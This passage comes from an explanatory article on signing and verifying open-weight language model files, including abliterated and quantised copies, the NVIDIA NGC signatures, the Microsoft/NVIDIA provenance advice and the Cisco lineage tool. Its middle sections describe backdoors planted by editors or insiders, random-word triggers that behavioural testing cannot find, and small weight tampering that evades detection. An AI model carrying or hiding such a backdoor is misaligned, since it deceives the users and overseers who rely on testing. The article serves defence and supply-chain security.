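A user who wants the original Qwen model could reject the altered copy by requiring Alibaba's signature. But a user who wants an abliterated version can't expect Alibaba to sign it, so the only available signature would be the editor's. As with a quantised copy, that signature would be valid whether or not the editor had added a backdoor. The official model would also pass verification if an insider at Alibaba had planted a backdoor before the company signed it.

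A developer can reduce this last risk by inspecting the weights before signing. NVIDIA signs the models in NIM, its packaged services for running models, and also audits their code and weights. But an audit may miss a backdoor, and the signature doesn't show how thorough the audit was.

### Why provenance comes before testing

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that they should confirm which model they have before testing what it does. It states that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." As Help Net Security explains, somebody may have changed or repackaged a model before the company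 received it. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a good test score doesn't show that the file is the developer's.

Backdoors strengthen the argument for verifying the exact file, because testers don't know the trigger. If the trigger is four words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of finding it. Knowing the exact file also lets a company rely on the developer's published safety tests, which apply only to the model the developer tested.

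A checkpoint still needs testing after its signature confirms its origin. In research quoted by Help Net Security, the security company F5 noted that developers of Chinese open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data, and that users have no guarantee that the training process was secure. A valid signature doesn't solve either problem. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend monitoring models after deployment and keeping separate safeguards, such as input and output filters, that a company can update quickly.

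The two companies advise recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Some tools offer weaker evidence than a signature. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, for example, compares the structure and weights of two models to judge whether they share an origin. It judged 107 of 111 test pairs correctly, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. However, the tool looks for similarities that survive fine-tuning, so a backdoored copy would probably still match its parent.

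Liu and Tsai tried to detect tampering in quantised files by measuring how far the weights differed from an honest rebuild. In their tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between honest rebuilds, and a targeted change went undetected. They therefore rely on rebuilding the file exactly.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs its models routinely. It has signed models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and calls itself the first major hub to offer signatures. Signed models carry a "Signed" badge, which only means that a signature exists, so users still have to verify it. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so a model altered between training and publication would still get a valid signature. The catalogue also includes other developers' models, and its example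 of the badge is on a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature there shows which files NVIDIA published, but doesn't prove that Meta made them.

Adoption elsewhere is harder to measure. The best available figure is still Meiklejohn and colleagues' estimate of under 2%, which covers only signed uploads to Hugging Face. The hub had more than 2 million models by April 2026, but nobody appears to have published the share with an OMS signature. Liu and Tsai found that none of 198 repositories recorded how to rebuild a quantised file, but this does not measure how many models are signed.

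NVIDIA may soon have more influence over the largest of these gaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The controls in the title are Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developers can use to test models for risky behaviour and retrain them to reduce it. These tools deal with how a model behaves, so they don't replace a signature.

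Even if every large developer signed its releases, many users would still run files that someone else made. The 198 quantised repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample came from 61 publishers, and the publisher of a quantised model is usually not its original developer. Users would need a trusted key for each publisher whose files they run, and software that rejects unsigned copies. Data on how many users check signatures is even scarcer than data on signing, and download counts don't help because a hub can record a download but not whether the user then checks the signature.
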